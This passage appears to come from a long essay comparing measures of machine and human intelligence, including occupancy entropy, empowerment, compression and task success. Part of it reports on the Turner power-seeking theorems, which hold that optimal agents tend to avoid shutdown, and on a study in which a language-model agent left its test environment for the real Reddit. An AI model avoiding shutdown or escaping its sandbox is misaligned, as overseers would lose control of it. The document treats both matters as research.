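The principle also worked in a more complex body, a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers couldn't calculate the values exactly, so they trained a neural network to estimate them. The robot learned to stay on its feet, walk, jump and spin without any reward for doing so. When the researchers added food and a limited energy supply, the robot went directly to the food before wandering off. In a later study, *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, occupancy agents played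 with objects and used them as tools to reach more space.

These agents look purposeful although nobody gave them a goal. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) attributes this to the long-term part of the sum, which keeps the agent from acting as randomly as possible at every step. But Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues decided which events would end the agent's freedom, and they acknowledge that internal states such as energy, together with states the agent can't leave, are critical for interesting behaviour. By making starvation permanent, they gave the agent a reason to seek food without rewarding it for eating.

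The experiments show that the occupancy agents behaved more variedly than reward-seeking agents with the same average lifespan, but not that they were better at staying alive. To make the reward-seekers more varied, the researchers had them act at random some of the time, just often enough that they lived as long on average as the occupancy agents. The reward-seeking mouse and pole controller were trying to survive for as long as possible, and would have done at least as well at this without the added randomness.

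Including the second entropy term, which rewards unpredictable results, changes the agent's behaviour considerably. In a version of the four-room grid, one room moved the agent to a random neighbouring square whatever it did. Agents with β above zero were drawn to this room, more strongly as β increased. Agents with a high enough γ spent less time there because they couldn't reliably get food in it.

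In another simulation, the agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With β = 0, it left the fence open about half the time because the pet's freedom had no value to it. With β = 1, it kept the fence open almost all the time because the pet's movements then counted as unpredictable results of its own actions. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism. But the β term also makes an agent value noise it can't control, so β = 0 is better for measuring the agent's own options.

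### Empowerment and the free energy principle

Empowerment measures an agent's control over the future instead of the variety of its choices. It is the maximum information that the agent's next n actions can carry about the state that follows them:

E(s) = max I(next n actions; resulting state)

Here, I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing the actions.

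Suppose a panel has four buttons and each lights a different lamp. An agent that presses one button can choose among four outcomes, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons ring the same bell, its empowerment is zero, but its action entropy can still be 2 bits because it can choose among four actions.

The two measures also give different results for the world with three rooms. The start has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because its three actions lead to three different rooms. But if nothing the agent does in the hall changes its state, the hall's empowerment is zero, like the pit's. An agent that moves towards the state with the highest empowerment would have no reason to prefer the hall.

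Empowerment is harder to calculate for distant futures. The information that a sequence of actions carries about a sequence of states isn't the sum of the information at each step, so there is no exact Bellman equation, and a computer has to go through every possible sequence of actions. With five actions available at each step, there are 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and almost ten million over ten steps.

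According to the free energy principle, an agent acts to stay in the states it expects or prefers, such as a healthy body temperature. In an approach called active inference, researchers build agents on this principle and give each one a target for how often it should be in each state. The agent chooses actions that bring its future states as close to the target as possible. It may also seek observations that reduce its uncertainty about the world.

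Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, in one recent version of this theory, an agent that knows its environment has no reason to vary its actions except when two are equally good. If the result of every action is certain, such an agent behaves just like one that earns a reward of 1 for each step it survives.

*Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) found that agents built on empowerment or the free energy principle settled into a small set of behaviours, while occupancy agents continued to behave in varied ways. On the four-room grid, the empowerment agent in the 2024 paper moved back and forth between the food and the middle of a room, from which it could reach the most places. The table compares the principles in simulations of a cart and pole.

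| Principle | What the agent maximises | How it treats the pole |
|---|---|---|
| Causal entropic force | Entropy of all paths up to a fixed horizon | Swings it up and balances it |
| Maximum occupancy | Discounted entropy of actions and results | Keeps swinging it from side to side |
| Empowerment | Information that the next n actions carry about the result | Holds it nearly upright with constant corrections |
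| Free energy | Match between future states and a target | Keeps it away from large angles |

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, tested whether the difference persists when agents can't see everything. They put agents on a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. Food came and went at random, and an agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. Each agent therefore had to track how likely each source was to have food.

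The occupancy agent explored when it had more than about half of its maximum energy, and went to find food when it had less. The active inference agent stayed near one food source, where it could eat and check for food. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had limited it to a horizon of five steps because longer ones took too much computing. That horizon didn't reach the other source, so the agent's lack of exploration is weak evidence about empowerment in general.

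They also varied how randomly the active inference agent acted. At the most random setting they report for this comparison, the entropy of its location was 2.7 nats, equivalent to spending equal time on about 15 squares. At the least random, it was 0.7 nats, or about two squares, but the agent lived longer. At an intermediate setting, it lived about as long as the occupancy agent and acted about as randomly, but it switched between food sources only 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent. Making an agent more random is therefore not enough to make it explore as widely as the occupancy agent.

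The research group that proposed the maximum occupancy principle made all these comparisons, and it judged agents partly by variety, which occupancy agents maximise. The occupancy agent has a discount factor, γ, although Mylonas and Moreno-Bote describe it as having no parameter to tune, unlike the active inference agent, whose randomness is adjustable. In the world with three rooms, changing γ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the occupancy agent tens of thousands of times more likely to enter the pit.

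## Turning discounted entropy into a test score

No established benchmark ranks people and machines by the discounted entropy of their actions, so a tester who wants such a score has to design the test. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proposed this entropy as something agents try to maximise, and most researchers who have measured similar quantities did so to train agents or explain behaviour.

### Designing the test

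The tester first lists the actions available in each situation and decides what ends a run. An agent scores nothing after its run ends, so what ends a run determines which mistakes lower its score. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an early version of the maximum occupancy paper, makes death permanent. If the game restarted after each death, a reckless agent would lose very little.

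γ also determines how long a run must last. With γ = 0.9 and four actions, all steps after step 44 together add less than 1% of the maximum total, so the tester can stop there. With γ = 0.99, the tester needs 459 steps for the same precision.

The tester then runs the agent many times. If a program reports the probability of each action, the calculation is simple. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, write discounted entropy as an average over runs, where the total for one run is

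Σ γᵗ (−log₂ pₜ)

and pₜ is the probability of the action that the agent took at step t.

Finally, the tester divides the average by the best achievable value, which a computer can find by solving the Bellman equation if the world is small. In a large world, nobody knows this value, so the tester has to use the best agent so far as the reference, and a later agent may score above 100%.

### Three agents in three rooms

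In the world with three rooms, the best policy earns 18.0 bits at γ = 0.9. An agent that always acts at random enters the hall, the corridor and the pit equally often, so it earns

log₂ 3 + 0.9 × (20 + 10 + 0)/3 = 1.6 + 9 = 10.6 bits

or 59% of the best value. A planner that always enters the hall and then acts at random earns nothing for its first choice, because that choice is certain. It still earns 0.9 × 20 = 18 bits afterwards, so it scores almost 100%.

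At γ = 0.5 the best value is 2.8 bits. The random agent scores 1.6 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.6 bits, or 92% of the best value, and the planner scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 bits, or 71%. The ranking has reversed, although neither agent has changed. This happens when γ falls below about 0.61, because the random first choice then adds more entropy than the planner gains by choosing the hall over a random room.

A third agent enters the hall and repeats the same action for ever. It scores 0 at either setting.

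### Variety used and options held

The third agent is in the best room and could take any of four actions at any moment. It scores zero because action entropy measures how much an agent varies its actions, regardless of how many are available. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position also scores zero, however well it plays. A program that picks at random among 32 legal moves scores 5 bits for that move but loses nearly every game.

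This is a serious problem for the criterion, because much of its appeal comes from cases where an agent is short of options, such as the chess player with one legal move left. It also makes the score easy to raise. If the third agent tossed two coins at each step to choose its action, its score at γ = 0.9 would rise from 0% to almost 100%, though it would have learned nothing.

Empowerment avoids the problem because it takes the maximum over all the ways an agent could choose its actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, stress that it concerns potential actions, so an agent gets credit for effects it could produce, even if it never does. But empowerment describes an agent's situation rather than its skill, so a grandmaster and a beginner have the same empowerment in the same chess position. A tester could score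 an agent by adding up the empowerment of the situations it reaches, with later ones discounted.

Suppose each action in the hall and the corridor lights a different lamp, so every action has its own result. One-step empowerment is then 1.6 bits at the start, 2 in the hall, 1 in the corridor and 0 in the pit. The table gives each agent's score as a share of the best possible value.

| Agent | Action entropy, γ = 0.9 | Action entropy, γ = 0.5 | Empowerment, γ = 0.9 | Empowerment, γ = 0.5 |
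|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts at random | 59% | 92% | 54% | 72% |
| Enters the hall, then acts at random | almost 100% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Enters the hall, then repeats one action | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With empowerment, the planner beats the random agent at both settings, and the agent that repeats itself ties with the planner.

The drawback is that the tester has to know what every available action would lead to, including those the agent never took. The tester can try them all in a simulator, but only over a few steps, because the number of sequences grows so quickly. For worlds without chance, Salge and colleagues save time by trying only a sample of the sequences, which can lower the estimate. A thousand sequences can lead to at most a thousand outcomes, or 10 bits, while the true figure for ten steps with five actions each might be as high as 23 bits.

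### One action or several?

Action entropy also depends on how the tester labels the actions. Suppose the tester replaces one of the corridor's two actions with seven buttons that all do the same thing. The corridor now has eight labels, which give 3 bits a step, or 30 bits in total at γ = 0.9. That is more than the hall's 20 bits, although an agent in the corridor can still do only two different things.

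Baram and colleagues give a smaller example, in which two of three actions lead to the same place. An agent that chooses evenly among the three actions goes there two times out of three, so its destination has an entropy of 0.92 bits. If it treated the duplicates as one action, the entropy could rise to 1 bit. The researchers therefore propose measuring the entropy of the next state. When the result of every action is certain, this amounts to merging the actions that lead to the same state. They can do this without a full model of the world, by training a program to look at the states before and after an action and guess which action the agent took. If several actions could explain the change, they count as one.

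After this repair, the difficulty lies in defining a state. Without the lamps, nothing an agent does in the hall changes its state, so all four actions are treated as one and the hall is worth no more than the pit. The random agent then scores 100% and the planner 0%, because the only variety that counts is which room an agent enters.

People and programs rarely choose from the same set of actions. A player with eight buttons can score at most 3 bits per press, while a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens can score up to 15.6 bits per token, much of it by phrasing the same command in different ways. A fair test would give both the same buttons and the same time between presses.

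### Estimating entropy from behaviour

People can't report the probabilities of their actions, so a tester has to count what they do when the same situation comes up repeatedly. Small counts make behaviour look more predictable than it is. Someone who chooses evenly among four actions has a true entropy of 2 bits per choice. Estimates average 1.75 bits from ten choices and 0.75 bits from two, and an estimate from a single choice is always 0.

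In a long game, few situations recur exactly. The tester can group similar ones together, but that can make the entropy estimate too high. A player who always turns left at a river and right at a mountain is perfectly predictable, yet would have a measured entropy of up to 1 bit if the tester counted both as "obstacles". People also learn as they play, and the tester can't distinguish a change of mind from randomness by simply counting choices.

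Many researchers instead measure the entropy of the states an agent visits. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) shows how much data this takes for simulated bodies whose positions vary continuously. At each evaluation, the researchers ran an agent in 64 fresh copies of its environment and kept the same number of observations from each run, for a total of 50,500 states per trained agent. They then estimated entropy from the distance between each state and its fourth-nearest neighbour, which tends to be larger when the states are more spread out. All methods had to use the same scale, because switching from metres to centimetres would add 6.6 bits to the estimate for each measured length.

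Visits across many runs can look varied even when each run is monotonous. An agent that starts every run on a random square and never moves will eventually cover the whole grid. In *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026) therefore measured the entropy of discounted visits in two ways, over all runs together and separately for each starting point. They trained agents to explore grids with walls, rewarding some for varied actions, some for varied positions over all runs, and some for varied positions in future steps.

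In the grids that were harder to explore, the agents rewarded for varied actions covered the positions least evenly. The third group usually did best when the researchers measured each starting point separately. But when the agents also had to reach a goal, no kind of variety gave a significant advantage under the best settings. Learning became unstable as γ approached 1. The results depend on which features of the world the tester counts. Bolland and colleagues say it is unclear whether any single measure is best for comparing agents.

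*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a case where the less informative action gets the higher score. An agent doesn't know which of two worlds it is in. It can run a test, which always leads to state 0 in one world and state 1 in the other, or act at random, which leads to either state with equal probability. Either way, it then stays there. With γ = 0.9, the start accounts for 10% of the discounted visits. The test therefore has a visit entropy of 0.47 bits and the random action 1.37 bits, although the agent can learn about its world only from the test.

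Calculating the best possible value may be easier than measuring an agent's score. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026) present a method in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* that finds a policy with high long-run visit entropy through repeated updates, without repeatedly running the agent. They have tested it only on grids where each action always has the same result in a given position.

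### Empowerment in language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) comes closest to a working test for machines. It scores an agent by how much information its present action carries about its state at a random later time. γ sets how far ahead that time tends to be. A neural network learns to distinguish the state that actually followed from states taken from other runs. The more the network improves when it is also given the agent's action, the higher the score. The network also learns to treat different descriptions of the same state alike.

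The researchers used each agent's actual choices instead of the best possible ones, so an agent that always did the same thing in the same state would score zero here too. Their agents received many goals, which gave them reasons to act differently in the same state. A tester could do the same with the chess program by sometimes asking it to lose.

Song and colleagues first checked the method on a small grid with movable boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, because they could also calculate the score directly in both. The method's values and the directly calculated ones had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. When the agents could no longer write out their reasoning before acting, their empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and they earned less reward.

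The researchers then tested four models on four kinds of website, and three sizes of one model on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The table shows how well different measures agreed with reward, which was higher for quicker successes.

| Measure | Rank correlation, websites (16 results) | Rank correlation, customer service (6 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
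| Entropy of visited states | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Action entropy | 0.09 | −0.54 |

Empowerment did best, but the evidence is limited. To pass the usual test of statistical significance, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.50 with 16 results and about 0.89 with six. Within three of the four kinds of website, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94, but each figure is based on only four models.

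The published results also show how much the choice of reward matters. GPT-4o averaged 0.59 bits of empowerment across the websites, while o3 and GPT-4o-mini both averaged 0.42. Yet o3 completed 99 of 655 tasks, compared with 92 for GPT-4o and 71 for GPT-4o-mini. A tester who cared only about finished tasks would rank o3 first of the three, but empowerment ties it for last. The o3 model often took more steps, which lowered its discounted reward.

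Some high empowerment scores came from failures. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in about 40% of its runs, often for the real Reddit. It reached many new pages and so scored well on empowerment, but it did badly at its tasks. In the shop, where every model failed more than 90% of the time, the smaller models issued commands that didn't exist. Each command produced a different error message, which the estimator counted as control. Song and colleagues also point out that more options aren't always better, since one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

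Once the researchers had recorded the agents' behaviour on the websites, estimating empowerment added only about 5% to the cost of collecting the runs. The estimates were not very precise. In a test where an agent had to find and enter a password, they averaged 0.15 bits for correct passwords and −0.11 bits for wrong ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the error for wrong passwords was at least 0.11 bits, about three-quarters the size of the estimate for correct ones.

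### People and machines in the same game

People seem to seek options when they play without a set goal. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements two at a time to discover others, up to a total of 720. The paper defines an element's empowerment as the number of new elements it can help to make, which is 83 for *human* and one for *alien*.

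The researchers compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have tried. Empowerment had a weight of 0.38 in predicting the choice, and a preference for rarely used elements had a weight of 0.22. Players were also more likely to keep playing after finding an empowering element.

In a follow-up experiment, 97 people played a similar game with ordinary names and pictures, and 98 played a version with nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The preference for empowering elements disappeared in the second group. People had been relying on what they knew about the world to guess which elements would be useful, so a score based on this game would partly measure general knowledge.

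*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compares four language models with the same players on *Little Alchemy 2*. Within 500 attempts, OpenAI's o1 found 177 elements, people averaged 42, GPT-4o found 35, and two Llama models found 25 and 9. The comparison favours the models because each made all 500 attempts, while 90% of the people stopped sooner.

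The researchers also varied temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Raising it is the most direct way to increase a language model's action entropy. At higher temperatures, the larger models repeated themselves less and performed moderately better, but most of the new combinations produced nothing. The models' preference for empowering elements didn't change significantly.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the only study here that scores people and machines on both entropy and empowerment. 24 adults and 26 children played *Crafter*, a game like *Minecraft*, for up to 20 minutes. They learned what the buttons did but received no goal. The researchers also trained three kinds of agent for a million steps each, rewarding one for reaching unfamiliar states, one for the entropy of the states it visited,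 and one for survival and achievements in the game.

To make the comparison possible, Lidayan and colleagues removed five actions that wouldn't fit on an ordinary game controller. They also included an agent that acted at random but did nothing 47.5% of the time, to match how often people pressed a button.

Adults scored higher than the children and every kind of agent on both the entropy of visited states and empowerment. The agent trained to maximise entropy scored lower on entropy than the other two trained agents, so a low score may reflect the training method more than the goal. Among the people, both measures rose with the number of achievements unlocked.

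Part of that last result may come from how the researchers defined a state. They recorded what the player was facing and carrying, and any improvement in health, food, water or energy, but not the player's position on the map. Many achievements consist of collecting materials or making tools, and each new item puts the player in a new state. A player who unlocks more achievements will therefore tend to get a higher entropy score, whether or not variety helped them play well.

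## Choosing between the criteria when they disagree

Nobody seems to have measured the same systems by all three criteria, so the table combines measurements with reasoning. It compares the file compressor gzip, the base language model Llama 2, a chess program that always plays the same move in the same position, an agent that acts at random, and an adult human. Task success is the average over 50 games, with each game capped at 100% of a typical human's score. The last column gives the entropy of one choice, calculated as if the three systems that can type choose among 50,000 tokens. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is ten times as large.

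| System | Compression (lower is better) | Task success | Entropy per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 2.6 bits per byte (measured) | No score, since it takes no actions (reasoned) | 0 bits (reasoned) |
| Llama 2 | 0.7 bits per byte (measured) | Between 0% and 100% (reasoned) | About 3 bits (reasoned) |
| Chess program | Infinite on chess games (reasoned) | 2% (reasoned) | 0 bits (reasoned) |
| Random agent | 8 bits per byte (reasoned) | 0% (by definition) | 15.6 bits (reasoned) |
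| Adult human | 1.4 bits per letter (measured) | 100% (by definition) | About 3 bits (reasoned) |

The compression figures come from different tests. Llama 2's figure leaves out its 14 GB of weights, and the model had probably seen the Wikipedia file in training. The human figure is for newspaper sentences written in a 27-symbol alphabet. The ranking of the systems is therefore more reliable than the gaps between their scores.

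gzip predicts text better than a random guesser because it finds repeated strings, but it has no goals and makes no choices. Llama 2 beats the human at compression and would lose to them at most games, because many of the bits it saves come from spelling, punctuation and common phrases.

Suppose a chess program gives its own next move a probability of 1 and every other move 0. Its code length becomes infinite as soon as a player makes a different move. The program can beat any human at chess, but if chess is one of 50 games in the test, winning at it adds only 2% to the program's average score.

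The random agent does badly at prediction and tasks but ranks first on entropy, because nothing makes it prefer one action to another. Llama 2 and the human have similar entropy because the model learned to imitate human writing, which has about 0.8 bits per character, or 3 bits per token of four characters. An untrained model's code length and output entropy both start near 15.6 bits per token. Both fall as it learns, so training improves its compression score and lowers its entropy score.

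### Prediction and planning

These disagreements would matter less if all three scores reflected one underlying ability, and the best candidate is prediction. Bennett (2022) notes in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* that an agent that predicts the future more accurately is, other things being equal, better able to reach its goals.

Marcus Hutter described a working example in The Conversation in 2013. His group built approximations of AIXI, the agent that maximises universal intelligence, from two standard parts. A file compression algorithm learned to predict the game, and a random search used those predictions to test possible actions. The program learned to play Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. The table shows that neither a compressor nor a random agent achieves anything at tasks alone, but the two together could play games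 once the program had a reward and a rule for choosing the most promising actions.

A predictor can also act by imitation. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that optimal text compression is harder than passing the Turing test. A machine that knew the probability of every human reply could choose replies with those probabilities, and no judge could tell it from a person. But a machine that only imitates is limited by the people it imitates. For example, a perfect predictor of club players' chess moves would play at their level and blunder as often as they do.

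Bennett argues that compressing past experience into the shortest description is neither necessary nor sufficient for the best performance. For example, an agent that knows only that the number 4 was acceptable could infer the rule "x = 4" or the rule "x is divisible by 2". The first rule is shorter, but the second applies to more cases. Bennett prefers the "weakest" model, meaning the one that can complete the widest range of tasks, and reports experiments in which choosing by weakness substantially outperformed choosing the shortest description.

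His proof holds within his own formal model, where an agent makes a single decision that is either good enough or not. It weakens the claim that compression and success must go together in every agent, but it doesn't overturn the evidence that compression tracks average ability among base language models.

### What the option-keeping theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) also link success to keeping options open. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, they prove that in certain environments, the best policies for most reward functions keep more options available.

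Suppose an agent is at a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. Another leads to a room with one place where the agent can stay indefinitely, and the third leads to a room with two such places. The agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so the rewards it collects on the way make no difference.

If every state has a different reward, those rewards can be shuffled among the states in many ways. Each of the four places where the agent can stay, including shutdown, has the highest reward of the four in a quarter of all possible shuffles. The best policy therefore avoids shutdown in at least three-quarters of them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves this figure, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half. The paper suggests that in Pac-Man, dying immediately is best for perhaps one reward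 function in a million.

"Most reward functions" has a precise meaning here. For any reward function, at least half of its shuffled versions must favour the action with more options, leaving ties aside. The theorems also require several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, the agent can see which state it is in, and its policy is the best possible one.
- The futures open after one action include a copy of the futures open after the other. In other words, after swapping the labels of some states, the agent can do everything in the larger region that it could do in the smaller one.
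- If the result is to hold for every discount factor, the agent must have no other way into either region. The version for average reward compares only the places or cycles where the agent can remain for ever, and these must not share states with the other cycles worth choosing.

The agent in these theorems knows its reward function from the start, so it has no need for flexibility. It tends to enter the larger region because the best place is more likely to be there. Once it reaches that place, it stays, and its action entropy is zero. The theorems therefore support measuring the options an agent has, as empowerment does, rather than how much it varies its actions.

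Even then, more options bring less and less benefit. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best reward per step that an agent could get from there, leaving out the reward for the state it is already in. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent can choose among k places to stay, its power in the long run is

k / (k + 1)

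The expected reward is 0.50 with one place, 0.67 with two, 0.91 with ten and 0.999 with a thousand. The entropy of an even choice among k places is log₂ k. Going from ten places to a thousand triples this entropy, from 3.3 bits to 10, but raises the expected reward by only about 10%.

Keeping options open can also mean taking a longer route. In one of the paper's examples, going north gives an agent more power than going north-east, and from the north it can reach every place to stay that it could reach from the north-east. But with rewards drawn at random, north-east is the best first move two-thirds of the time.

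Options are useful only if the agent can find them. In another example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions, and exactly two of them lead to two extra destinations. An ideal agent has more power where those actions are available, but a real one would almost certainly never find them and would do better in a place with two destinations that are easy to reach.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes how the theorems count options. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move within but never leave. Each state could stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every other room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. But a sensible agent would see that these states are much the same, so counting states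 doesn't show that it would choose Dreamland or that it would avoid shutdown.

Thorstad also points out that an agent pursues its own goals, not shuffled versions of them. An agent that values shutdown most will still choose shutdown, even if most shuffles would make it prefer a room. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, so the shuffles need not be equally likely. The theorems give a reason to expect many successful agents to preserve options when nothing is known about their goals, but they don't show that having many options makes an agent succeed.

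### A lookup table that can hold a conversation

Both task success and action entropy judge an agent by its behaviour. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) says the best argument against such tests is that an agent could have memorised its behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic version in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Block imagined a list of every possible one-hour typed conversation in which one side comes across as a sensible person. After each message from the judge, a simple machine searches the list for conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would pass the Turing test, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He inferred that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

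No one could build Block's lookup table, because it would need too many entries. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, suggests limiting each message to 500 characters. With only letters and spaces, there are about 10⁷¹⁶ possible first messages of that length. At 1.22 bits per letter, about 10¹⁸⁴ of them would look like ordinary English. But Block's argument requires only that such a table be possible in principle.

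The table would do well on task success in conversation, and choosing randomly among suitable replies would also give it some action entropy. Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed adding a compression requirement to exclude it. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, quote the proposal that the agent should also have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain".

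The reasoning is that finding a general theory, such as Newton's law of gravity, is a form of compression. One can record observations as a theory plus whatever it fails to predict. If the theory is good, this record is much shorter than the raw observations. Block's table contains no theory and stores every case.

A size limit easily excludes a table with 10¹⁸⁴ entries, but it is much less useful against ordinary memorisation. If a 14 GB model has memorised 1,000 leaked test questions with their answers, at 500 bytes per pair, they take up half a megabyte, or less than 0.004% of the model, so no sensible size limit would reveal them.

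Small programs can pass narrow tests without being generally capable. Sanghi and Dowe's program did this on IQ tests, although people had to rewrite most of the questions into a form it could read. A compression requirement therefore helps only if the test also covers a wide range of tasks.

McDermott imagines a compact program that simulates a human mind, and a table that stores the program's reply to every possible conversation. He argues that anyone who would call the program intelligent should say the same of the table, because the table is only the program with its replies computed in advance.

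Whether this table meets Dowe and Hajek's requirement depends on whether size means stored size or Kolmogorov complexity. The table's stored size is enormous, but its Kolmogorov complexity is small, because the compact program and a short set of instructions would generate all of it. A tester can measure only the stored size, since no general method finds the shortest program that generates a given table. Nobody can measure either size for what a person knows, so a test that applies the same requirements to people and machines can't include this one.

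A tester can often expose memorisation through behaviour alone. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that his machine's use of language, rather than its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. McDermott notes that the machine needs a fixed time limit and judges who don't confer. If a judge keeps talking past that limit, the machine's lookup table has no more stored replies. For real systems, too, new questions are a better safeguard against memorisation than a limit on size. The compression requirement works as a reply to Block's thought experiment but adds little to a practical test.

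### Predicting and benefiting from predictions

Chen combines prediction and success instead of choosing between them. The January 2026 paper compares six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting accurately. Chen finds prediction the most promising but incomplete. Two people may both foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella. If prediction were enough, a weather forecasting system would count as intelligent.

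Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction. The second part, which Chen calls gainability, consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be. Suppose two people expect a large olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and rents them out when demand is high. The second person benefits more from the same prediction.

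This definition includes something from all three criteria. Accurate prediction corresponds to compression, benefit corresponds to task success, and thinking of many possible actions corresponds to having options. But options matter only as a way of finding a better action, so an agent gets no credit for options that bring no benefit.

Chen suggests testing people and machines in the same simulated world, where the tester controls what they know. In a laundry simulation, for example, the tester could ask when to hang clothes out and when to bring them in, then score prediction from the answers and benefit from how wet the clothes are at the end.

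The definition does not settle how to combine the two scores. One agent might forecast rain correctly 95% of the time and leave 20% of the clothes wet, while another forecasts correctly 80% of the time and leaves 5% wet. The tester has to decide which difference matters more. The benefit must also come from the prediction rather than luck. A tester could check this by giving the agent a misleading forecast in some runs and seeing whether the agent changes its plans.

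Chen admits that the combined definition is less simple than prediction or reward alone. Chen also says that current AI agents can't yet be scored because they can't pursue a benefit or predict spontaneously, which means imagining possible futures without an outside prompt. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, since a system could hardly win those unfamiliar games without predicting the results of its actions and using those predictions. Testers can report both scores without settling whether such a system truly benefits.

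### Choosing by purpose

A laboratory that wants to track its base models during training should measure compression, in bits per byte, on text that people wrote after the training data ended. It should always cut the text into pieces of the same length and report web pages, code and other material separately. It should also state the size of the model and how much text it used.

Alongside these figures, the laboratory should report scores on a varied set of tasks. It should first give each base model the same short period of further training, so that differences in later training don't distort the comparison. If compression of code improves while compression of new web pages stays the same, the cause is probably a change in the training mix. A model that predicts old text much better than similar new text has probably memorised some of the old text. If compression keeps improving but the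 task scores stop rising, the laboratory shouldn't treat the lower loss as a general gain in ability.

Task success is the right criterion for comparing a finished system with people at work. The tasks should come from the job, and the baseline should be people who do that job with their usual tools. The tester should report what share of those people the system beats, how long each side took, what the work cost, how many attempts the system had and what software it ran in. An average can hide rare but serious mistakes, so the report should also describe the worst failures.

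The most informative check is to test the system on new tasks. Suppose a system resolves 80 of 100 customer complaints from an old test set but only 55 of 100 equally difficult recent ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the old score probably reflects familiarity with the test. Another warning sign is that the people who receive a high-scoring system's work keep having to redo it.

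When an agent's goals are unknown, it may score low on a chosen task only because it is pursuing a different goal. A tester can instead measure the agent's options with the discounted sum of empowerment. Action entropy is less suitable as the main score because it is zero for deterministic agents, but it is worth reporting as a sign of whether the agent uses its options.

The tester should also list the available actions, what counts as a state, what ends a run, the value of γ and each agent's starting resources. Ideally, the tester should give results for several horizons. For example, Turner and colleagues describe a simple environment where empowerment depends on whether the agent looks ahead an odd or even number of steps.

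A random agent should take the same test. If it scores nearly as well as the others, or if a small change in γ reverses the ranking, the result is weak evidence of skill. As a further check, suggested by Thorstad's Dreamland, the tester can add a sealed region of interchangeable states to a simulation. If entering it raises an agent's score, the measure is counting states that differ only in label rather than useful options. An agent that keeps giving up options to reach the same outcome probably has a goal, and the tester can then measure how well it achieves that goal.
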